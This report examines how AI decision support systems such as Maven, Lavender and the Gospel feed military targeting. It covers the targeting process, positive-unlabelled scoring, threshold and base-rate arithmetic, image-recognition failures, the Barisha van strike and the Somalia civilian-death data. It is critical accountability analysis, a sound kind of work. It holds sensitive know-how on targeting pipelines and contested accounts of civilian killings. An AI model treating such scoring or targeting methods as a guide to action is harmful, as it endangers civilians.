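# Civilian harm from AI-generated targets and strike plans: accountability and the limits of human review

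## How an AI recommendation becomes an air strike

Military targeting means choosing people and objects to attack, ranking them, and matching a weapon or some other response to each. Several armed forces now do part of this with AI decision support systems, software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person. The American system, Maven, built by Palantir, merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield and proposes strikes. Israel's Lavender system rates people in Gaza as suspected fighters, and its Gospel system recommends buildings to attack.

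Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to search drone footage for militant hideouts, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command used it by March 2026. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) quotes Pentagon officials as saying that the number of users then doubled within the year and that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven has made strikes more accurate.

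The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, lists three rules in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that bind every attack, with or without AI. Distinction limits attacks to fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians. The ICRC told the United Nations in 2025 that the humans who use a system must comply with the law and must themselves determine whether an attack is lawful.

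### Advice and autonomy

According to Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), a decision support system can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend an action. A person then decides whether to act on the output, whereas an autonomous weapon needs no one at that point. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

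An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it. When a decision support system makes the same mistake, nobody is hurt unless a person believes it and orders a strike. Blanchard and Bruun therefore conclude that the safety of these systems depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output.

AI decision support systems can pose as serious a risk to civilians as autonomous weapons. Armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), though the ICRC also sees those limits loosening. Decision support systems recommend people and buildings in inhabited towns as targets. They can also influence far more of the process, including the target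 list, the choice of weapon and the assessment afterwards, whereas an autonomous weapon carries out the last phase of an attack.

The boundary between them can depend on a setting. An American Patriot air-defence battery detects and selects targets. In manual mode, its operator then decides whether to engage them, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages them alone. Policy can also keep an operator in control of a weapon that is able to act alone. The Altius drone can run a whole mission without help, but its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target, according to Just Security.

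### From sensor data to a nomination

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature by the AI Now Institute and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, follows an invented target through types of software that armed forces already use. In the scenario, an army is watching a town in enemy territory. Its software compares satellite images for anomalies and flags twelve sites in a month. At one of them, a disused community centre, unmarked trucks come and go.

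So far this is only detection, and nobody has identified an enemy. The army draws an electronic boundary around the building and logs every phone that crosses it. One phone crosses and sends a text message, which software intercepts and translates. The analyst on shift can see the original but does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away. The English version contains the words "launching soon", which trigger an emergency procedure.

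The software next matches the phone's SIM card to its registered owner, a 30-year-old man called Christo. A separate program has already scored the town's residents from 1 to 10 for the likelihood that they belong to the opposing army, and it classifies anyone who scores seven or above as a member. Christo's score of seven is based on two social media posts that the software classes as possible support for the enemy, six phone calls to enemy soldiers in two weeks, three trips past a large base, and his Facebook connections, about 30% of whom are in the opposing army. The analyst has three minutes to review all this, skips part of it and confirms the classification.

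Command sends a surveillance drone. Its software detects trucks and four people loading objects, which it labels as large boxes or crates. It classes the four as military-aged males based on their size and gait. An analyst concludes that the load is probably connected with recent attacks and recommends an urgent strike. This is a target nomination, in which somebody proposes a person, building or vehicle as a candidate for attack.

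Airwars wrote the story to show failure, so it isn't evidence of how often real analysts behave this way. It does clearly show how one output becomes the premise of the next judgement. The case for the strike holds only if the translation is right, the registered owner is carrying the phone, the score is right and the crates contain weapons. If each condition had a 90% chance of being true and the errors were independent, all four would be true only about 66% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since an analyst who has just read "launching soon" will interpret the posts and the crates in that light.

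### Vetting, estimates and approval

Several people handle a planned American target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US manual on joint targeting, sets out the sequence. Once staff have identified a potential target, they open an electronic folder for it and add intelligence, operational and legal information. Software can gather much of this information.

The next step is target vetting, in which intelligence agencies check whether the analysts have understood what the target is and does. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make this check optional and reserve it for targets that the commander thinks analysts could easily mischaracterise or that may have a civilian use as well as a military one, because vetting everything would take analysts away from the riskiest cases. The agencies' findings do not bind the commander. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb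 Civilian Casualties?* makes the optimistic case that AI could make vetting quicker and more accurate. If it did, there would be much less reason to limit vetting to some targets. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) reports that the Pentagon's own manual on target development warns in bold type that a lack of diligence can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States.

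A board then validates the target by confirming that it fits the commander's objectives, the rules of engagement and the law of war. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals, schools and religious sites, and update it as information arrives.

Trained staff prepare the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian deaths and damage that the strike will cause. Computer models predict a weapon's effects from factors such as the target's size and hardness and the bomb's angle of fall. People choose the weapon and can change the plan to lower the estimate. ISMLLW (2018), a set of training slides from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, includes a sample target card for a headquarters. The card gives two casualty figures, apparently 250 for a daytime attack and 12 for a night attack. Below the card is the instruction "Night time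 attack only". The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not let the estimate alone determine whether a strike goes ahead. If the expected harm passes a set threshold, the decision goes to the secretary of defense or the president.

A military lawyer advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. The lawyer does not normally investigate the facts, so if an entry in the target folder is wrong, the advice can be legally sound but based on a false description of the target.

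The commander who makes the final decision works largely from summaries. At this stage, the commander approves, rejects or amends a ranked list of targets. Staff have already condensed each target's folder into a brief, and the most senior commander normally hears a summary of the resulting plan. Maven now does some of the staff's work by identifying the unit best placed to hit a target and generating courses of action, each with munitions and a direction of attack. Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders once had to consult eight or nine systems and can now go from identifying a target to acting on it in one. This saves time, but it may also remove some of the points at which a second office would have reviewed the case afresh.

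The public does not know how closely anyone reviewed each of the 13,000 targets in Iran. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, calls the degree of human oversight there unclear. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine without publishing it. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays Bloomberg's report that the new text envisages AI starting some steps under human supervision, where an operator previously had to start each one. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's tools do not select and strike targets on their own.

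### Strike and damage assessment

After approval, the assigned unit plans the mission. Shortly before the attack, somebody has to confirm that the target is still at the location in the folder and still matches its description. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want this identification to continue throughout the engagement, in case the situation changes. Software can help with tracking. Israel's reported "Where's Daddy?" system uses phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. An operator or aircrew then releases the weapon on a commander's order.

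Damage assessment starts with whether the weapon hit and what physical damage it did. A fuller assessment, which can take days or longer, covers collateral damage and whether to attack again. According to Klare, Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Even an accurate report that a building is in ruins does not show whether the people inside were fighters. Unless someone checks who they were, an attack based on a mistaken identification can be recorded as a successful strike and inform the next target list.

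### Planned strikes and strikes at short notice

The process described so far is deliberate targeting, in which staff know of the target in advance and schedule an attack or hold one ready. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear, or become reachable, during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list its steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Staff still check the law, the no-strike list and collateral damage, but they have to finish before the target moves. The same standards of care apply in principle, though the manual accepts that staff may know these targets in less detail. A single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete most of the steps with a much shorter approval process. The commander may also accept a higher risk for a few exceptionally important targets.

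The community centre in the Airwars story fits partly into both categories. The army had a month to study the building and could have treated it as a planned target, but the text message and the trucks turned it into an emergency, which led to the three-minute limit. More planning time does not make a strike safe, though, because while more people have looked at a planned target, its file has also had longer to go out of date.

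### What can be uncertain about a target

Civilian status, meaning whether the law of war protects a person or object from direct attack, depends on facts that sensors capture unevenly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish a target's physical characteristics, such as shape, heat and location, which people or sensors can generally perceive, from its functional characteristics, which concern what it does and are "often difficult to discern". Image recognition relies on physical characteristics, but the legal question usually depends on functional ones.

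The first uncertainty is the person's identity. Christo's name came from telecoms records, but a brother or a customer could have been carrying his phone, and camera software can confuse people who look alike or travel the same roads. Better data might settle who it was.

The man's role is harder to establish than his identity. Even if the analyst has the right man, calls to soldiers and trips past a base would fit a fighter, a soldier's cousin or a driver who delivers bread to the barracks. More data of the same kind may raise the man's score without showing which of these he is.

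A building's use can be similarly hard to determine. Trucks and crates at a disused community centre could hold weapons or food aid, and soldiers and civilians can use the same building at once.

Even when the target is undoubtedly military, the proportionality judgement also depends on who else is present. On the sample target card, the number of other people present changed from 250 to 12 depending on the hour of the attack. Sensors can easily miss people who are indoors or don't have phones.

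Finally, any of these answers may be out of date. A fighter leaves his unit, a family moves in, or a barracks building becomes a school, as happened in Minab, Iran, before the February 2026 strike. Software that reads an old record correctly will repeat its error and give no sign that the information is out of date. As a partial remedy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that intelligence agencies should have another chance to raise concerns before an attack, especially when considerable time has passed since validation.

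## Scoring people as suspected fighters

Unless a fighter wears a uniform, cameras usually can't show that he belongs to an armed group. Armies therefore look for people whose contacts, movements and phone use resemble those of known fighters. A classifier, software that learns from examples to sort cases into groups, can make that comparison across a whole population. Israel's Lavender is the best-known example, though much about its use in Gaza is in dispute. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the investigation that revealed the system, relies on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war.

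### Learning from known fighters

According to the officers, the army gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learned what these people had in common, looked for the same characteristics in surveillance data on other residents, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100.

In February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture about a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that this was either Lavender or a tool based on the same technology, and identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier would learn from confirmed fighters and confirmed civilians, but this method uses some known fighters and a much larger number of people whose status nobody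 has established. A common shortcut is to treat all the unlabelled people as civilians during training, although some of them are fighters.

The resulting score is hard to interpret. Suppose the army has identified a quarter of all fighters, and these are typical of the rest. In a group of people whose data give each of them an 80% chance of being a fighter, only a quarter of the fighters are labelled, so the model learns to score each person at 20%. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) explains that to recover the true figure, the army has to know what share of the unlabelled population are fighters. One officer told +972 that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and didn't know who they were. A Lavender rating of 80 therefore need not mean an 80% chance of being a fighter, even if people with higher ratings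 are more likely to be fighters.

In 2021, Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 when the war began, published a guide to building such a "target machine". His examples of suspicious features include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Nobody outside the military knows whether Lavender used these features. If it did, the war would have made them less reliable. By September 2024 the fighting had displaced virtually everyone in Gaza, according to Human Rights Watch, so a change of address did little to distinguish militants from other people.

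Sariel also wrote that the more information the machine has, the better, but that depends on how the machine uses it. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines a system that tracks 1,000 attributes and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, and so matches five on average. In a city of a million innocent people, about 226 would reach 15 by coincidence. By the same formula, doubling the attributes to 2,000 without changing the threshold would raise that number to roughly 83,000. A competent developer would raise the threshold or give weak features less weight, so this isn't a forecast for Lavender. But an analyst who sees 15 matches in a file could easily mistake them for overwhelming evidence.

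### Turning scores into a list

Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn scores into a list of suspects. In the Airwars scenario, a threshold of eight instead of seven would have left Christo off the list, even with the same posts and phone calls.

A lower threshold catches more fighters but also marks more civilians as military targets (false positives). *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) describes this trade-off for facial recognition, and it applies equally to membership scores. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) gives an invented example with ten features. Someone with all ten has a 90% probability of being a fighter, someone with nine might have a probability of 75% or 80%, and someone with eight has a probability of 70%. Statistics can supply these probabilities, but people have to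 decide which is high enough to justify an attack.

The threshold for Lavender reportedly changed with the demand for targets. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said they were under constant pressure to produce more targets, and on days without enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, B. said, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. The names a lower threshold adds have the weakest evidence. For example, if 10% of a list of 27,000 names is wrong, and a lower threshold adds 10,000 names of which 40% are wrong, then 18% of the combined list is wrong. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes from the available evidence that the military used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy.

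### What the officers described

About two weeks into the war, according to +972, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found it 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. At its peak, the system had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. B. reported spending about 20 seconds on each person to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a civilian man.

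Some of the officers defended the approach. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior militant and must accept some mistakes. Wolf also sees no inherent reason why software should produce more false positives than people. Testing this would require the error rate of analysts doing the same job by hand, which neither the officers nor the military gave.

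Lavender marked 37,000 people, but it is not known how many of them Israel attacked as a result. The officers' accounts also differ on timing. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two, which would have left almost no time for it after the army approved the lists. Another said the army put everyone Lavender had marked into its tracking software a few weeks into the war, when ground troops entered Gaza. The number of deaths attributable to Lavender depends heavily on which officer is right.

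### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies that software selects its targets. In a statement from June 2024, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says the database isn't a list of people eligible for attack, and analysts may not identify someone as a target solely because he appears in it. Under the IDF's rules, an analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and a commander then decides whether to strike. Each strike also requires a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm. The IDF argues that its tools make errors less likely by bringing the most relevant and recent intelligence to the analyst's attention.

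Much of this is compatible with the officers' account, because the IDF is describing what its procedures require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. If officers spent 20 seconds on a target, they broke the IDF's requirement to examine every target independently, or someone had relaxed it.

The two sides contradict each other on what the software does. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who is one. This denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which an IDF officer described rating people by their similarity to known militants and setting a threshold. The officer may have been describing a different tool from Lavender, and he too stressed that people make the final decisions. But the lecture shows that the military had a tool for predicting who was a militant.

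Human Rights Watch sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer when it published its assessment that September. It examined four tools, including Lavender and the Gospel, and concluded that they use faulty data and inexact approximations. In its view, positive-unlabelled learning is not an adequate basis for identifying lawful targets. It also warned that a phone is a poor stand-in for its owner, especially in a war, when people change numbers and devices. These criticisms of the method hold up without inside access. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tools, or measure their error rates, and it called for impartial investigations into whether they had contributed to unlawful deaths. Wolf also uses the reported version of Lavender only as an illustration, without assuming that the military used it that way.

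### Why a small error rate can produce a long list of civilians

Suppose a million people live in an area and 30,000 of them are fighters. The base rate, the share of fighters among everyone the system examines, is then 3%. A model that finds 90% of the fighters lists 27,000 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 970,000 civilians, it adds 9,700 names, and about 26% of the list is wrong. The share of mistakes is this high because there are so many more civilians than fighters.

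If *b* is the base rate of fighters in the population, *r* is the share of fighters that the model flags, and *f* is the share of non-fighters that it wrongly flags, then non-fighters make up *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *rb*] of the list. Cutting *f* from 1% to 0.3% reduces the number of non-fighters listed to 2,910, which is still about 10% of the list.

An Israeli military intelligence database from May 2025 listed 47,653 people as active in the two groups' armed wings, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. This gives a rough real-world figure of about 2% of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The table applies the same assumed 90% detection rate to both populations.

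| Population | Fighters | Non-fighters wrongly flagged | Correct names | Wrong names | Wrong share of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 0.3% | 27,000 | 2,910 | 10% |
| 2,300,000 | 47,653 | 1% | 42,888 | 22,523 | 34% |
| 2,300,000 | 47,653 | 0.2% | 42,888 | 4,505 | 10% |

An army would improve these results far more by screening a narrower group, or by requiring independent evidence for every name, than by making the score slightly more accurate. If it screened only Gaza's men and boys, roughly half the population, the base rate would double and the 34% would fall to about 20%. The IDF says its analysts require independent evidence for every name.

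In the example with a million people, the model has to flag fighters at 300 times the rate at which it flags non-fighters for only 10% of its flags to be wrong. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates the same ratio for COMPAS, software that American courts use to assess the risk that defendants will reoffend. For violent crime, the ratio is 4.3. With a base rate of 3%, only about 12% of COMPAS's flags would be correct. Recognising a current member of an armed group from intercepted phone calls may well be easier than predicting a future crime, so Lavender could be much better than COMPAS. But its ratio would have to be about 70 times as high, and no public test shows that it is.

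Lawyers and judges don't always consider the base rate. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) criticises the European Union's highest court for not addressing it in a ruling on the mass screening of passenger data. The arithmetic is also easy to get wrong. Andersin writes that a 0.1% false positive rate among 200,000 people would produce 2,000 wrong matches, but the correct number is 200.

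### What a "10% error" measures

The 10% that +972 reported is the share of sampled names that the checkers judged to be wrong, not the share of Gaza's civilians whom Lavender wrongly marked. If Lavender had marked 10% of civilians, its list would have included more than 220,000 of them.

A 10% error rate among 37,000 people means about 3,700 were wrongly listed. This estimate assumes that the sample was representative and that the error rate stayed the same when the threshold moved. A constant error rate is unlikely if lower thresholds brought in more police officers and rescue workers. Even with a representative sample, if the staff checked 300 names, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 13%.

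The check measured only whether the names belonged on the list. Wolf separates classifying a person from the later step of identifying and locating him, which can fail independently. B. said the most common mistake occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or somebody else, whom the army then bombed at home. Here the army may be right about the phone's original owner and still attack the wrong person. The 10% figure also excludes relatives and neighbours who die in a strike on a correctly identified fighter.

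It's also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. +972 first describes the result as 90% accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but later says the other 10% were not members of Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer on its payroll could count as affiliated without belonging to the military wing.

### Membership, association and the law

The IDF says the law allows its forces to attack members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and people who are directly participating in hostilities. Working for a Hamas-run ministry does not by itself put someone in either group. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, and that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely enough to cover civil defence workers. A model trained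 on these employees' communications would pick out people who communicate in similar ways, many of whom would be civilians.

Wolf distinguishes legally determinative features, which make someone a lawful target, from proxy features, which only tend to accompany them. Carrying ammunition for an armed group is legally determinative. A uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are lawful targets as members of the enemy's forces, but it is a very reliable one in a conventional war. Membership of a WhatsApp group is much weaker evidence. Software can combine many weak proxies into a stronger one, but the result is still a probability that someone belongs to whatever category the training labels describe.

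Better data can bring the model's predictions closer to the labels. But if the labels include people who are not lawful targets, a more accurate model will flag more of them. Suppose 10% of the 27,000 "fighters" in the earlier example are police officers and rescue workers who take no part in the fighting. With the lower rate of false flags, about 10% of the list would still be wrong according to the training labels, but about 19% would be wrong under the legal standard.

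Human Rights Watch raises a related concern about how broadly Israel defines terrorist groups and membership in them. In the West Bank, Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups and detained people for membership alone. If the military used similarly broad definitions to train Lavender, the scores would reflect them. Under the law of war, by contrast, a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt. Membership can also lapse. One of +972's sources asked whether someone who had left Hamas still counted as an operative, and a model trained on old contacts could easily score him as one.

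Wolf first proposes establishing the false positive rate for each set of features. The reported sample check was an attempt at something similar, although 90% agreement on affiliation gives a commander little information about how many of the people are lawful targets. Wolf argues that an extremely high rate, if human operators fail to correct it, could make attacks indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. Below that level, the law requires whatever further precautions are feasible, and commanders may weigh the military disadvantages. Halving an error rate of two in ten prevents far more wrongful attacks than halving a rate of one in a hundred, so it is harder to reject because of those disadvantages.

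### Who was killed

The most detailed evidence on the dead comes from the database of 47,653 names, which listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. The Gaza Health Ministry's total death toll was then 53,000. Those figures would mean that at least 83% of those killed were civilians, or about five for each fighter. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) uses data from the conflict monitor ACLED and reports an even higher proportion for the renewed offensive that began in March 2025.

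The 83% could be too high or too low. The database leaves out fighters whom the army couldn't name and people who fought without belonging to either group, so the number of fighters killed is probably higher than it shows. The ministry's total probably leaves out many deaths too. The military's first statement to +972 did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the military called the figures incorrect without explaining why.

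These figures cover the whole war and every kind of attack, so Lavender's error rate can't be calculated from them. Five civilian deaths for each fighter would be possible even if every name on the list were correct, since the army reportedly bombed many of these men at home with their families. A high civilian share is consistent with either an inaccurate list or an accurate one used under permissive rules about civilian deaths, though a low share would have been strong evidence against the officers' account.

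The database casts doubt on how the army labelled people after killing them. The army's Southern Command had estimated that 17,000 militants were dead, largely from commanders' reports and without a list of names. +972 and its partner Local Call had earlier described a battalion in Rafah that killed about 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, although an officer there testified that all but two were unarmed. "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death," an intelligence source said. If the military used such records to train or test a classifier, it would be treating dead civilians as confirmed fighters. No public evidence shows whether it did.

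## Recognising people and vehicles from the air, and the record of civilian deaths

Lavender reportedly rated people from records of their contacts and phone use, whereas Project Maven started with pictures. In 2017, American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, describe five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. Satellites add to the backlog. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, one analyst would have needed 85 years to review a single day's images from the satellite company Maxar in 2022. Much of what the public knows about Maven's early results comes from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson.

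### How the software marks an object

Image recognition software learns from images that people have labelled. Someone draws a box around each truck and labels it "truck", and the training process adjusts the software until its own boxes and labels match. A single algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book. When the software searches a new image, it proposes boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and discards those below a threshold. Setting this threshold involves the same trade-off as setting Lavender's.

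In Maven, the marks appear as yellow boxes on live drone or satellite pictures. CSIS, an American think tank, says analysts remain responsible for checking the labels.

Video caused trouble at first because the software examined every frame separately. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the marks flickered as the software found an object in one frame and missed it in the next. If it finds a man in 60% of frames, and the video runs at 30 frames a second, his mark is missing from 12 frames every second. Marking him with a box was safer than using a solid blob, which could hide whatever he had on his shoulder, possibly a weapon.

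The label describes only what an object looks like. Fighters and civilians drive the same pickups and motorbikes, so even a correct "truck" label doesn't show whose truck it is, and the analyst needs other evidence to decide that.

### Why recognition fails

Software trained in one place can perform badly in another. Maven models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, snow and Russian tanks with their turrets blown off caused errors. Engineers had more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021–22 and kept about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

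Foliage, decoys and camouflage also reduce accuracy. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

These failures endanger civilians in different ways. If the software misses a camouflaged tank, the army loses a target, but if it marks a farmer's truck as a military vehicle, the farmer may die. A miss also endangers civilians when the software overlooks a person standing near the target, because the attackers will then underestimate how many people the strike will kill.

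Recognition mistakes may be more dangerous when they are plausible. In Somalia in 2017, early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan the following year the software identified trees as people and rocks as buildings. An analyst would reject a flying bus at once, but may well accept a length of pipe labelled as a rocket launcher.

Confidence scores can make this worse. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the wrong training data and called the system "confidently wrong". An operator who believed the score would have expected one mistake in every ten detections, but there were seven or eight. Raising the minimum score for accepting a detection wouldn't have removed those mistakes, because the system gave them high scores.

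### What the accuracy figures measure

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites figures from Manson's book showing that Maven's first models were less than 30% accurate, and at times less than 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed an improvement, with Maven correctly identifying about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. However, Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

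Air Force Times repeats the Pentagon's accuracy figures but doesn't explain which kind of accuracy they measure. A figure of 60% could describe a system that finds 60 of 100 real trucks and marks nothing else. It could also describe one that finds all 100 trucks but marks 67 other things as trucks, so that only about 60% of its marks are right. The first system would miss 40 trucks, while the second could direct analysts to many civilian objects.

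Even software that is worse than an analyst can help if it makes different mistakes. If the figures mean that the software finds 60% of real objects and the analyst 84%, and their misses are independent, both would miss an object only about 6% of the time (0.40 × 0.16). The benefit would be smaller in practice, since fog and foliage hide the same objects from both. The software would also add false detections. Long after the Americans began using Maven to help Ukraine, it was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, or 500 in a search of 50 square kilometres.

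Maven's image recognition has probably improved since the 2024 figures, but the newer public figures are mostly about speed. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reported that by November 2025 the models were detecting objects nearly five times faster than before and had made billions of detections. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's image work in 2023, refers to "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war with Iran. The old 60% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many of the strikes on Iran were mistakes, and no newer public figure can replace it.

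### The van at Barisha

A correct detection can still lead to the deaths of people who may have been civilians. On 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Their surveillance focused mostly on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle the military's human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack.

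The vehicle was a van with three men in it. The survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, says they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and partial use of his left hand.

NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) reported that the military says the men were combatants, though it found no weapons. In the military's account, troops fired two volleys near the village at the start of the operation to keep civilians indoors. At 11:26 p.m., they saw the van approach an intersection where American forces had just fought combatants. The van turned towards the compound, with troops about 344 metres ahead, and they watched it drive another 165 metres.

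The military's June 2020 assessment concluded that the men posed a threat because they hadn't heeded warning fire. NPR (2023) found that the fire had given them little warning, and Barakat said that he and his friends saw no warning volleys. According to Truthout, Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation, told NPR that this appeared to be one of many cases in the past 20 years in which American troops killed civilians they had mistaken for a threat. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, later opened a second review to make a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians, according to NPR. Central Command never released the results.

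If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the mistake was in judging what the van's approach meant. A more accurate detector wouldn't have corrected that. Maven may have contributed to the deaths by drawing attention to a van that people had overlooked, but the van was driving towards American troops, who might have noticed it and fired anyway. Maven's part in the raid became public only with Manson's book in 2026, years after NPR and Airwars began challenging the military's account.

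### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

One case can't show whether image recognition leads to more or fewer civilian deaths overall. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's analysis of Somalia, where the Pentagon introduced Maven in December 2017. The analysis compares the two years before that date with the two years after, using Airwars' records of strikes that local or other sources attributed to American forces. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from the counts in Bot Mutiny.

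| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect the higher rate.

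That higher rate may be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. Even if the risk to civilians from each strike hadn't changed, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. A few strikes can also account for most of the deaths in a count. By the United States' own count, two of its strikes on Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). That is far more than the minimum civilian death count for all 153 alleged strikes in Somalia.

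The method also has limits. Much of the information from before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, so the main source of the data changed partway through the second period. Reporters can miss deaths, and it can be hard to tell whose aircraft carried out a strike. Official figures are not a good substitute. The Intercept (2020) reported that in February 2020, US Africa Command admitted to only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 alone that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

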